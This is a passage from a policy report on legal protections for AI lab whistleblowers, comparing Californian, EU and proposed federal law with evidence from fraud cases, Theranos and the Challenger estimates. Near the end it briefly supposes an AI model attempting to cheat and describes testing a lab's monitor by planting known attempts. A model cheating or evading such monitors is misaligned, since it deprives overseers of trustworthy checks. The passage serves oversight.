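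Everyone else at the lab must rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law, which protects only reports of lawbreaking (Bullock and Arnold, 2025, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*). But SB 53 expanded what counts as lawbreaking by requiring large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks or risk fines of up to $1 million per violation. A recruiter with good reason to think the lab skipped a test it had promised to run can therefore report a violation of law. The recruiter's estimate of the chance of catastrophe would not strengthen the legal claim.

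### Telling a regulator

SB 53 also protects a covered employee who reports the danger to California's Attorney General or a federal authority. From 2027, the Attorney General must report to the legislature on these disclosures each year while protecting employees' confidentiality. These reports should give outsiders their first official figures on how often lab staff make such disclosures.

Two federal rules help employees who suspect lawbreaking. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 shields people from liability under trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, forbids anyone to impede a person from telling SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to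 enforce an NDA. The SEC has applied the rule to both private and listed companies.

Both rules cover a danger only if it involves a suspected violation. The 15 per cent estimate might interest the SEC if the lab had assured investors that its models were under control while its own tests showed otherwise.

Employees in the European Union have different rights under the Whistleblower Directive (*Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, 2019). Article 87 of the *EU AI Act* (2024) extends the Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. Article 87 has applied since 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the EU amended the Act to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not change the date for Article 87. Before August 2026, according to Pingen, people who reported breaches of the Act to the EU's AI Office relied mainly on its promise of confidentiality.

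The Directive protects workers only if their working relationship falls under EU law, according to a guide by Koivula and Koch. An engineer in San Francisco with a Californian contract can use the AI Office's reporting tool but can't rely on the Directive if the lab then dismisses them. Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, is outside the EU and has its own whistleblowing law.

The Directive covers reasonable suspicions about breaches that have happened or are "very likely to occur". The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a lab that has not done so is already in breach, even if the catastrophe an employee fears has only a 15 per cent chance of happening. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the protection extends to risks from models that a company uses only internally, which were the models that most worried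 the unnamed sources in November's Axios report.

If an employee shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation and the employer must justify what it did. People who report anonymously keep these rights if somebody later identifies them. But the Directive works through national laws, and the European Commission found in 2024 that several countries' laws fell short on what people could report and how well they were protected.

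### Telling a member of Congress

It is unclear whether SB 53 protects an insider who speaks to a legislator, because the law does not define "a federal authority". A court could decide that the term includes senators or that it covers only agencies. The Directive's official channels are for reporting to national and EU authorities, not to American politicians.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 does protect reports to members of Congress. It covers employees of companies with publicly traded shares, such as Alphabet, Meta and now Anthropic, but only if they report suspected fraud or violations of securities rules. The employee with the 15 per cent estimate would need reason to believe that the company had deceived its shareholders about the danger.

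### Telling a survey researcher or a journalist

None of these American laws lists researchers or journalists among the people to whom an employee can safely report. A survey answer of "15 per cent" reveals no confidential information, but the lab could still punish the person who gave it. A lab could probably also forbid staff to answer outside surveys about their work, because SB 53 restricts only policies that block reports to its listed recipients. SB 53 does not list outside assessors either, so it would not have protected Tomek Korbak's conversations with METR.

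Some general Californian laws may help:

- Sections 1101 and 1102 of the Labor Code stop employers from controlling their employees' political activities. In 1979 the state's Supreme Court interpreted this to include championing a cause, so an interview that calls for a pause in AI development has a better claim to protection than a bare risk estimate.
- Section 232.5 lets employees discuss their working conditions, but not trade secrets. A danger to the public is not obviously a working condition.
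- Government Code section 12964.5 limits non-disparagement terms that would stop employees from discussing unlawful acts in the workplace. It does not help with dangers that are legal.

The Directive also protects some people who speak publicly about a breach. They can do so if they reported it to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time, usually three months. They can also go public immediately if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage, or that reporting to the authorities would lead to no action or expose them to retaliation. An AI catastrophe could well be irreversible, but an employee who put its probability at 15 per cent couldn't be sure a court would agree that this was high enough to justify going public.

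California also has a shield law that prevents courts from holding journalists in contempt for refusing to name a source. The law helps the employee stay anonymous, but offers no protection if the lab identifies them by other means.

The table below assumes the employee gives specific evidence for the estimate. The last column shows what a bill now before Congress would change.

| Recipient | Safety employee in California | Other employee in California | Employee with an EU contract | Under the federal bill |
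|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Protected if the danger is catastrophic | Protected only for suspected lawbreaking | Protected for a suspected breach of EU law | Protected if the lab failed to respond properly |
| Regulator | Same | Same | Same, if the regulator is a national or EU one | Same |
| Member of Congress | Unclear | Unclear, except for fraud at a listed company | Not an official channel | Same |
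| Survey researcher | No specific protection | No specific protection | Unclear, and doubtful if nothing becomes public | Not protected |
| Journalist | Unclear for political advocacy, otherwise not protected | Same | Protected in emergencies or after official channels fail | Not protected |

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would cover current and former employees and contractors of any company, whatever their job. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the U.S. Attorney General, any member of Congress, or someone inside the company with authority to act.

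Three kinds of information would qualify: a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security weakness that could let somebody steal leading AI technology, and a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The third matters most for risk judgments. It has no threshold of 50 casualties, so an employee could report a much smaller danger than under SB 53.

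Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, says that employees would only have to act in good faith, not prove that anyone broke the law. The bill's wording is a little stricter, since the employee must "reasonably" believe that the conduct qualifies. A sincere fear with no basis would not be enough. Bullock and Arnold think reports of "highly speculative future harms" would probably go unprotected. A risk estimate of 15 per cent given without reasons would be vulnerable to that objection, especially if the employee could not explain why the figure was not 1 per cent.

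An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the Secretary made no final decision within 180 days. An employee who won would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into private arbitration first.

Six senators, three from each party, introduced the bill as S.1792 in May 2025, and the House has a companion, H.R.3460. In June 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A broader draft law, the Great American AI Act, also contains protections. All of these were still proposals in August 2026, when Sayidali, Ganz and Koch compared them in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection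 Right On Its First Try*. As of early December, there were no reports that any had become law.

### Proposed amendments and employers' objections

AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a think tank, support the bill but want to change it. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) set out their amendments in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The first would delete the words "failure to appropriately respond". As the bill stands, an employee has to show both that a danger exists and that the company responded inadequately, and the company can point to almost any response in its defence. An engineer who told a regulator about the danger on the day she discovered it might have no protection, because the lab would not yet have failed to respond.

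Other amendments would cover more people and more kinds of report. Staff at independent evaluators often have no contract with the lab whose model they test, so the bill would not protect them if the lab retaliated. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement. They would also protect employees who refuse illegal orders, people who report violations of state AI laws, and people who go public after official channels fail or when danger is imminent.

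The bill does not state whether "back pay" includes equity. Anthropic engineers report median pay of about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If a court counted only the cash half, doubling a year's back pay would give an engineer about $557,000, which only replaces what they lost. Counting equity would give them about $1.1 million. AIWI and CARMA want the bill to include equity explicitly.

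They also propose presuming that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation, as California already does for some claims. Under their proposal, companies could be fined up to 1 per cent of their worldwide revenue, and individuals who deliberately retaliate could go to prison.

Employers have said little in public against the federal bill. Bullock and Arnold noticed no substantial resistance from industry in mid-2025. They take seriously one employer concern, that a very broad law could let a disgruntled employee hand technical secrets to a competitor. The bill reduces that risk by protecting only disclosures made to government or within the company. In California, industry groups opposed SB 53 as a whole, while Anthropic supported it.

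The amendments would give employers more to object to. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work could file a report first and benefit from the 90-day presumption, although the company could rebut it. A lab with $40 billion in revenue could face a $400 million fine over one dismissal. An employee who went public might reveal details that help attackers. AIWI and CARMA would not protect public disclosures of classified information, but a lab's most dangerous test results may not be classified.

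### Why employees may still stay quiet

These laws mostly help people after they have spoken and suffered for it, so an employee deciding whether to speak has to predict how a court would treat their case.

Many employees also don't know which parts of their contracts are void. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, examined private employers' practices in *Protections For Whistleblowers and Others* (2026). It found that practices that create trust may encourage employees to report wrongdoing, while fear of retaliation may discourage them. In a passage quoted by the law firm Outten & Golden, GAO warned that NDAs "may have a chilling effect" even when they are unenforceable and don't prohibit the report. Sayidali and colleagues go further, writing that sweeping NDAs do chill reporting because employees don't know they are unenforceable. That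 is plausible, but GAO's warning doesn't show how many people stayed silent.

SB 53 partly addresses this problem. It requires labs to inform covered employees of their rights, either through notices in the workplace or through a yearly written notice that each of them acknowledges, but staff who aren't covered may never see a notice.

The harm can also come long before a legal case is resolved. Under the federal bill, an employee might wait 180 days before they can sue. Someone whose H-1B visa allows only 60 days to find a new sponsor might have to leave the country four months before then. Gitau and colleagues propose letting such employees stay and work for up to two years, renewable while their complaint is pending. A temporary court order under SB 53 could help sooner, but a judge would have to grant it.

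Future jobs are harder to protect. The federal bill would prohibit blacklisting, but it defines an employer as someone who pays the whistleblower for work, so it apparently would not cover a rival lab that rejected a known whistleblower. Even if it did, the applicant would seldom learn the reason for the rejection.

Retaliation is hard to prove even when the facts look suspicious. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53's favourable burden of proof would probably not have helped her, because harm to children from a chatbot does not normally meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

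### Voiding a clause or fining the company

Suppose a thousand people leave a lab after signing an illegal promise of silence, and the promise deters ten who know something a regulator should hear. If the law only voids the clause, the lab loses nothing by including it, because at worst it can't enforce the promise against an eleventh person who speaks anyway. OpenAI's exit agreements could similarly deter people without the company ever going to court.

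Rule 21F-17 lets the SEC punish a company for the clause itself. In its first such case, in 2015, the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000, although it knew of no one the wording had silenced. The SEC brought a record number of these cases in the 2024 financial year, according to Sayidali and colleagues, and one led to an $18 million penalty against J.P. Morgan Securities over agreements with customers, not staff.

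Fines give a company's lawyers a reason to remove the clause before anyone signs it. But a one-in-ten chance of an $18 million fine would have an expected cost of $1.8 million, which is trivial for a lab with billions in revenue. A company can also comply by adding a sentence that permits reports to government agencies. This helps an employee who wants to contact a regulator, but the rest of the contract can still deter them from talking to a journalist or researcher.

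The other laws fall between these two approaches. SB 53 forbids labs from even making contracts that block protected reports, but its $1 million fines are for breaking its separate rules on safety frameworks and incident reports. Employees have to enforce the contract ban largely through lawsuits. The Directive voids any waiver of the rights it grants and requires EU countries to penalise people or companies that hinder reporting, but each country decides the size of the penalty.

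AIWI and CARMA would add a ban modelled on Rule 21F-17 to the federal bill, but they drafted their 1 per cent fine for violations of the bill's section on retaliation. Congress would have to make clear that the fine also applies to a company that imposes an illegal clause without retaliating against anyone.

### Keeping survey answers out of court

A lab that suspects a former employee of breaking an NDA could sue and then try to obtain the person's survey answers. In American lawsuits, lawyers can usually issue a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony, without asking a judge first. A researcher who receives one can contest it, but researchers have no general right to protect their sources.

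Courts have differed on whether researchers must hand over confidential interviews. In 1998, a federal appeals court refused to give Microsoft the recordings of interviews that two business scholars, Michael Cusumano and David Yoffie, had conducted at its rival Netscape. The judges weighed Microsoft's need for the recordings against the damage that disclosure would do to research, and noted that Microsoft could question Netscape's staff itself. A lab trying to identify an anonymous respondent could argue that it has no such alternative.

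Researchers have been less able to protect their sources in criminal investigations. The sociologist Rik Scarce spent more than five months in jail in 1993 for refusing to tell a grand jury about his conversations with animal-rights activists. The appeals court that rejected his claim also covers California. Boston College later had to surrender some of its confidential interviews with former Northern Irish paramilitaries to help a British murder investigation.

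A certificate of confidentiality offers much stronger protection. The US National Institutes of Health issues them automatically for research it funds that collects identifiable, sensitive information, and other researchers can apply. With a certificate, a researcher may not disclose a participant's identifiable answers in a lawsuit, criminal case or legislative inquiry unless the participant agrees. The research normally has to be related to health, so a survey of catastrophe estimates might not qualify, though a study of stress among safety staff might. A certificate also doesn't stop a lab from searching its own laptops for traces of the survey.

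Most organisers will have to depend on data minimisation, which means collecting and keeping as little as possible. Nobody can obtain a name by subpoena if it was never recorded. The organiser should set deletion dates before the survey starts, because destroying data after a subpoena arrives can itself be an offence. Deleting the organiser's copy is not enough if the survey software company keeps backups or connection logs, since the lab can subpoena that company too. Payments can also identify people who never typed their name, for example if a $50 gift card is sent to a personal email address.

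A respondent who writes, "I told the board this in March," can be identified even if the organiser holds no names. The organiser can delete such details before storing the answer. Another option is to use an indirect question, so that even the complete file shows only that a person is more or less likely to hold a view.

Some studies need to record names, for example to interview the same employees again the next year. The organiser can store the names separately from the answers, perhaps with a partner in another country, but this may do no more than make a subpoena slower and more expensive to enforce. Respondents should know this before they answer, and the organiser can honestly promise only to fight a subpoena, since it may lose.

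## Whistleblowing in other industries: who speaks, what it costs and what it achieves

AI labs have had too few known whistleblowers for anyone to calculate how often speaking out works or ends a career. Finance and health care have had thousands, but nearly all the research on those whistleblowers concerns fraud, which is easier to prove than danger.

### Who reveals a fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, dropped those that looked frivolous, and read about 800 news articles per case to work out who first revealed the problem. The company's own management or board did so in 64 cases. Of the other 152, employees revealed 26 (17 per cent), more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, revealed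 22, journalists 20 and the SEC 10.

Employees exposed 12 per cent of the 216 cases. Their true share may be larger, because employees may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists. The study does not count Sherron Watkins, the best-known Enron whistleblower, because a regional edition of The Wall Street Journal had raised the alarm before her. It also leaves out frauds that nobody discovered.

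In health care, employees revealed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Dyck and colleagues attribute the difference to money. The American government pays for much of the country's health care, and people who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of what it recovers. Health care staff might also speak up more because patients could get hurt. Heavy regulation seems a less likely explanation, because employees in other regulated industries were not unusually likely to reveal fraud. The gap also remained after the researchers allowed for how hierarchical companies in each industry were. The whole sample included only 26 employees, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

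### How reward schemes work

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 to stop suppliers from cheating the Union Army. It lets a private person sue a company on the government's behalf. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) describes how these suits work. The suit stays secret at first, typically for about two years, while the Department of Justice investigates and decides whether to join. A company found liable owes three times the government's losses, plus a penalty for each false claim. The whistleblower receives 15 to 25 per cent of the money if the department joined the case and 25 to 30 per cent if it did not. For example, if a hospital overcharged the government by $10 million and had to pay $30 million, a whistleblower with a 20 per cent share would get $6 million.

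The SEC's programme dates from 2010 and does not require the whistleblower to sue. It pays people 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected when their original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. The percentage can go up if they reported the problem inside the company first, and down if they waited too long or took part in the misconduct.

The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts about 27,000 tips in the year to September 2025. Two people sent roughly 12,000 of them. The SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people and turned down 275. One whistleblower had saved investigators a lot of time but received nothing, because the SEC had collected no money from the wrongdoers when it decided the claim.

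The year before, awards totaled $255 million, according to Outten & Golden. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the 2025 total was the lowest since 2017 and that the SEC rejected all 24 claims it decided in the following quarter. By August, payouts for the 2026 financial year were running slightly ahead of 2025, but the average award had fallen to a historic low (Wang, 2026, *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*). Dividing awards by tips would not give a whistleblower's chance of being paid, because awards are usually for tips from earlier years and tipsters need not be employees.

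Rewards may also prevent some fraud. Chicago Booth describes research by Lee in which exposure to state versions of the False Claims Act lowered a company's probability of accounting fraud by 7 per cent. The SEC programme had a similar effect.

### Does money bring worse tips?

Critics of whistleblower rewards expect the money to attract baseless accusations and tempt employees to bypass their managers. Dey and colleagues tested this with 5,138 False Claims Act suits filed between 1994 and 2012. During that period, three regional appeals courts issued rulings that raised whistleblowers' expected earnings. The researchers compared courts in those regions with courts elsewhere, before and after each ruling.

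The number of suits rose by 6.9 per cent where rewards had gone up. The Department of Justice spent 36.5 per cent longer investigating the average suit, which it would have little reason to do if the new ones were obviously worthless. The share of suits that the department joined rose by about 3 per cent, as did the share that ended in a settlement. Employees were no less likely than before to have raised the problem inside the company first.

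However, fewer than 30 per cent of all the suits ended in a settlement. In an earlier draft with the same title, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) cited a similar figure as a reason for concern that rewards trigger many meritless claims. The later comparison is a better test of that concern, because a low settlement rate shows that most suits fail, but not that larger rewards make more of them fail.

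The comparison also can't show what would happen in an industry that went from no rewards to large ones, because the rulings only made an already generous scheme more generous. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* covers research by Ronghuo Zheng and Lin Nan, who argue that oversized rewards can discourage employees from talking to their managers and so delay repairs.

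### What regulators achieve with a whistleblower's help

Call, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, matched 934 employee complaints from 2002 to 2010 with SEC and Department of Justice cases over misleading accounts. Cases with a whistleblower ended in higher fines for companies and their staff, and longer prison sentences for executives. Regulators began proceedings sooner in these cases.

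In an earlier draft, summarised by JD Supra, 145 cases involved a whistleblower and the additional penalties came to more than $16 billion. Whistleblowers also lengthened the whole process by ten months on average, perhaps because they gave investigators more to look into. The process can take longer even when the investigation starts sooner.

Serious frauds may attract both whistleblowers and heavy penalties, in which case some of the difference would have existed without whistleblowers. The researchers also looked only at cases that regulators brought, so their results exclude warnings that regulators ignored. In May 2000, Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, gave the SEC evidence of Bernard Madoff's enormous investment fraud. He reported his concerns five times, but the fraud continued until 2008.

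### What a busy hotline means

Most concerns never reach a regulator. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports that employees and others made to more than 1,000 listed American companies. The data came from NAVEX, whose platform Anthropic also uses. About 55 per cent of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination. Only 8.1 per cent concerned workplace safety and 0.7 per cent accounting, although Congress had required the hotlines because of accounting scandals.

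Companies that received more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) gives figures from an earlier version of the study. A company whose hotline use was one standard deviation higher had 6.9 per cent fewer significant lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4 per cent less to settle them. Higher hotline use was not associated with more reports to regulators.

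A company may receive few hotline reports because it has few problems or because its staff distrust the hotline. A company with 10 problems whose staff report 80 per cent of them will receive 8 reports, while one with 20 problems whose staff report 20 per cent will receive only 4. Stubben and Welch's results suggest that willingness to report varies enough between companies to matter. They don't prove that the hotlines prevented the lawsuits, since a company that encourages reporting may also be better run in other ways.

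If AI labs published their hotline figures, outsiders would also need to know what the reports were about, because a hundred harassment complaints would be little evidence of how staff view the next model.

### What happens to people who speak

Fourteen of the 17 publicly named employees in Dyck and colleagues' study (82 per cent) said that they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Some had to leave their industry or their home town. George Galatis, an engineer who raised safety problems at the nuclear operator Northeast Utilities, received a settlement but became estranged from his colleagues, and said that he wouldn't do it again.

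Dey and colleagues studied a larger and more ordinary group by reading the lawsuits of 897 employees who had first complained inside their companies. The employees said their companies ignored 60 per cent of the complaints and opened internal investigations into 6 per cent. By their accounts, the companies fired 37 per cent of the employees, harassed 16 per cent and threatened 10 per cent. About a fifth reported no retaliation. People suing a company have reason to describe it harshly, so the true rates of ignored complaints and retaliation may be lower.

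Their later careers were less bleak than Dyck and colleagues' cases suggest. Among 89 whistleblowers with online career profiles, the average gap before the next job was 1.1 years, and 52 per cent found a job at least as good as the one they had left. The researchers compared whistleblowers with similar colleagues from the same companies and estimated that speaking out lowered their income by $5,500 to $6,500 a year, or 7 to 9 per cent, for up to a decade. But they inferred income from the neighbourhood where each person lived, so someone whose pay halved but who stayed in the same house would show no loss.

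Against this, Dey and colleagues set an expected reward of about $140,000, which they calculated by multiplying three averages:

18.5% chance of a settlement × $3.8 million settlement × 20% share ≈ $140,000

On those figures, fewer than one in five whistleblowers receive anything. Those who are paid get about $760,000 after an average wait of four years.

All these studies mainly cover known whistleblowers, which distorts the results in two directions. Imagine that 1,000 employees raise a concern with their managers. The managers deal with 900 of the concerns and punish 80 of the other 100 employees, and all 100 then go to court or to the press. A researcher who studies only those 100 will find a retaliation rate of 80 per cent, although the rate among everyone who spoke up was 8 per cent. But the studies may also understate the risk of retaliation, because the employees who would be treated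 worst may expect it and stay silent.

Legal protection has not obviously brought more employees forward. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened protection against dismissal at listed companies, and the share of externally revealed frauds that came from employees then fell from 18 to 13 per cent. It fell partly because auditors' share rose from 6 to 24 per cent, which left a smaller share for everyone else. Dyck and colleagues also point out that protecting someone's current job does little for their future career, and nothing if the company goes bankrupt.

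### Intending to report and reporting

Real whistleblowers are hard to find, so researchers often ask people what they would do about imaginary wrongdoing. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more closely related to whether people said they would report than to whether they actually did. So a factor that seems to make people willing to speak up in a survey may make little difference when they have something to lose. Workplace circumstances were the best predictors of retaliation.

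Some of the gap may be a statistical effect, since few people in any workplace report wrongdoing, and correlations with rare events tend to be weak. There is also little direct evidence on whether people who say they would report it go on to do so. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, notes that earlier studies repeatedly raised the concern that intentions may not predict action, but did not test it.

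Employees who see wrongdoing can also leave instead of reporting it or staying silent. In a survey of 330 management accountants by Casal and Bogui, *Predictors of responses to organizational wrongdoing*, respondents were more inclined to leave the company if the wrongdoing was serious and they expected retaliation. They were more inclined to stay and report it if they thought reporting would work. This survey, too, measured intentions, but the pattern is plausible at a lab, where an alarmed researcher can usually find another job. If the researcher resigns quietly, the lab loses someone who might have objected, and outsiders learn nothing about the concern.

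### The warnings at Theranos

Theranos was a Californian company that claimed to run many medical tests on a few drops of blood. John Carreyrou, the Wall Street Journal reporter who exposed it, recounts in *Bad Blood* (2018) how two young employees found that its machines were unreliable.

One of them, Tyler Shultz, helped check a syphilis test on 247 blood samples, 66 of which were known to be positive. The machines detected 65 per cent of the positive samples in one run and 80 per cent in another, so they missed about 23 infections the first time and 13 the second. The company's validation report gave a detection rate of 95 per cent, at which the machines would have missed about three.

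Shultz also had doubts about how Theranos handled proficiency testing, in which an outside body sends laboratories samples to check their accuracy. Theranos analysed these samples on other manufacturers' equipment, although it tested some patients' samples on its own machines. Shultz wrote to a New York State official under a false name and described the practice, and the official replied that it amounted to cheating.

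In April 2014 Shultz emailed his concerns to Elizabeth Holmes, the founder. Her deputy, Sunny Balwani, replied by belittling his understanding of the science, and Shultz resigned. His grandfather, the former US secretary of state George Shultz, sat on the company's board and at first believed Holmes. After Shultz began talking to Carreyrou, the company's lawyers pressured him to name other sources, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on legal fees.

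The other employee, Erika Cheung, had seen the machines fail quality checks in the laboratory. She resigned the same month, but did not write to the federal laboratory regulator until September 2015. Inspectors arrived within days. In January 2016 the regulator concluded that practices at the laboratory put patients in immediate jeopardy, and that year Theranos voided two years of results from its machines.

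Shultz and Cheung had worked at the company for only months, but they were right. Managers who judged the warning by the pair's seniority would have wrongly dismissed it. Rerunning the tests would have confirmed the warning in 2014, but the company withdrew its results only two years later, when a newspaper investigation and an inspection forced it to.

The reward system would have been little use even here. The SEC accused Theranos of raising more than $700 million by deceiving investors, but its 2018 settlement with Holmes included a penalty of only $500,000, half the minimum for a whistleblower award, and the company had almost no money left. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients.

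### From fraud to lawful danger

Fraud breaks a rule, usually leaves documents and can lead to a penalty large enough to fund a whistleblower's reward. An engineer who believes that a lab's next model has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe may have no violation, documents or penalty to point to. The lab may have followed every rule and disclosed every test result, and the engineer may simply think the lab is wrong to go ahead.

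Financial rewards for whistleblowers would be the hardest measure to transfer to AI labs. They could work if a lab had lied to its investors or to a government customer, because existing schemes already cover that. They would be harder to attach to SB 53, California's AI safety law, because its fines are capped at $1 million per violation. If the state adopted the SEC's top rate of 30 per cent, a whistleblower could earn at most $300,000 from one violation, about half a year's median pay for an Anthropic engineer. Under the SEC's own rules, the whistleblower would get nothing, because the SEC pays rewards only when sanctions exceed $1 million.

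Paying employees for the risk judgment itself would be even worse. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* presents a model in which rewards work only if courts are accurate enough at telling true reports from false ones. In the model, severe retaliation requires both larger rewards and tougher penalties for false reports. No court could apply this to a forecast, because an event with a 15 per cent risk usually doesn't happen, so even an honest and accurate warning would usually look like a false alarm.

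The enforcement results do not apply to lawful projects either, because there is no case for a whistleblower to strengthen. A regulator could use a whistleblower's warning to decide what to inspect or what rule to write next, but none of these studies measured that.

The findings about access are more likely to apply to AI labs. Employees discover fraud because they come across the evidence in their ordinary work, and they come across failed safety tests the same way. A manager can also resent, and retaliate against, an employee who calls a lawful launch reckless as much as one who reports false invoices, and the employee who criticizes the launch usually has less legal protection. How much retaliation would cost the employee is less certain, because AI researchers are in demand and might find new work sooner than the average whistleblower in Dey and colleagues' study. But a year without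 work would cost an Anthropic engineer on median pay about four times the expected reward under the False Claims Act.

The gap between intention and action should also make outsiders cautious about surveys that ask lab staff whether they would report a danger. It is safer to ask whether they have seen a problem in the past year, whom they told and what happened next.

The Theranos case suggests how an employee can make a technical warning easier to act on. Anyone with the 66 positive samples could have checked the claim that the syphilis test caught 95 per cent of infections. If a lab states that its monitor catches 95 per cent of a model's attempts to cheat, an engineer who believes the real figure is 65 per cent can ask for a similar test. Somebody would plant 66 known attempts and count how many the monitor missed. The result would show whether the lab's claim was true, but not whether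 the chance of catastrophe was 15 per cent.

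## Confidential reporting and staff surveys in aviation, spaceflight and nuclear power

Aviation, spaceflight and nuclear power have ways to ask many insiders about danger at once, without requiring them to accuse anyone. These methods supplement whistleblowing, in which people usually come forward one at a time after deciding that somebody has done something wrong.

### Feynman and the Challenger estimates

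In January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its seven astronauts. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Engineers had known for years that the rubber seals in these joints sometimes burned, but senior managers told the presidential commission investigating the accident that they knew nothing about it.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, wondered whether managers were equally out of touch with the rest of the Shuttle. As Feynman (1987) recalled, he asked NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center to let him question engine specialists without their managers, but managers came too. He gave three engineers and one manager a piece of paper each and asked them to write down the chance that the engines would cause a flight to fail.

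The engineers all wrote roughly 1 in 200, while the manager wrote that he could not quantify the risk. When Feynman pressed him, he said he was 100 per cent confident in the engines, then subtracted "epsilon", a tiny amount, which he put at 1 in 100,000.

The engineers could not adjust their answers to the manager's, because everyone wrote before anyone spoke. Their answers were not anonymous, since Feynman compared them in front of the whole group. It may have helped that the engineers didn't expect to contradict their manager. Feynman remembered their jaws dropping when the manager said 100 per cent.

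Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, describes a similar spread in estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle for any reason. Working engineers put it at about 1 in 100 and managers at about 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. The appendix also lists estimates for the engines alone and gives the Marshall engineers' figure as 1 in 300, not 1 in 200.

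| Who made the estimate | Chance that the engines cause a flight to fail | Chance of no such failure in 135 flights, if the estimate was right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent consultant | 1 or 2 in 100 | 26% or 7% |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 | 64% |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% |

Engineers at Marshall put the risk of failure over 30 times higher than the engineers who built the engines did. The builders may have known something the Marshall engineers didn't, or they may have been inclined to trust their own company's product. Either way, engineers disagreed with each other, so honesty among engineers and complacency among managers cannot fully explain the divide.

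### What the Shuttle's later record implies

The Shuttle flew 135 times and had two fatal accidents, according to The Planetary Society's *Space Shuttle, the World's First Reusable Spacecraft*. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of at least two losses would have been 39 per cent. At the managers' overall estimate of 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million, so their estimate was almost certainly too low.

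The Shuttle's record of losses is much weaker evidence about the answers on Feynman's pieces of paper, which concerned only the engines. Leaking seals destroyed Challenger, and wing damage from foam destroyed Columbia in 2003. No engine failure destroyed a Shuttle. If the engineers' estimate of 1 in 200 had been right, there was a 51 per cent chance of completing 135 flights without such a loss, so the engine record fits the manager's estimate slightly better than theirs. NASA also improved the engines after 1986, so the later flights are a poor test of either estimate.

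Even 1 in 100 was probably too low an estimate for the Shuttle as a whole. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used knowledge from 30 years of flights to recalculate the risk at different times. The risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights because NASA had not dealt with the main dangers. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, report that Hamlin's figure for the first flight was 1 in 12. They estimate that the risk just before Challenger was about five times what a detailed analysis would have predicted at the time.

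The recalculated risk may be too high. If the risk had been 1 in 12 per flight, NASA would have had only a 12 per cent chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger without losing a crew. But if the recalculation is roughly right, the engineers were far more accurate than their managers and still underestimated the danger several times over, because they shared some of the managers' blind spots.

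Although nobody in the room knew the true risk, Feynman's comparison showed that managers and engineers held very different beliefs about the same machine, which gave him a reason to look more closely at the engines. When he examined the Shuttle's software, he found that engineers and managers communicated well and kept to their safety standards. A lab's board could copy his method by asking safety researchers and executives to write down separate estimates of the next model's risk, then asking each group to explain any large gap.

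### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

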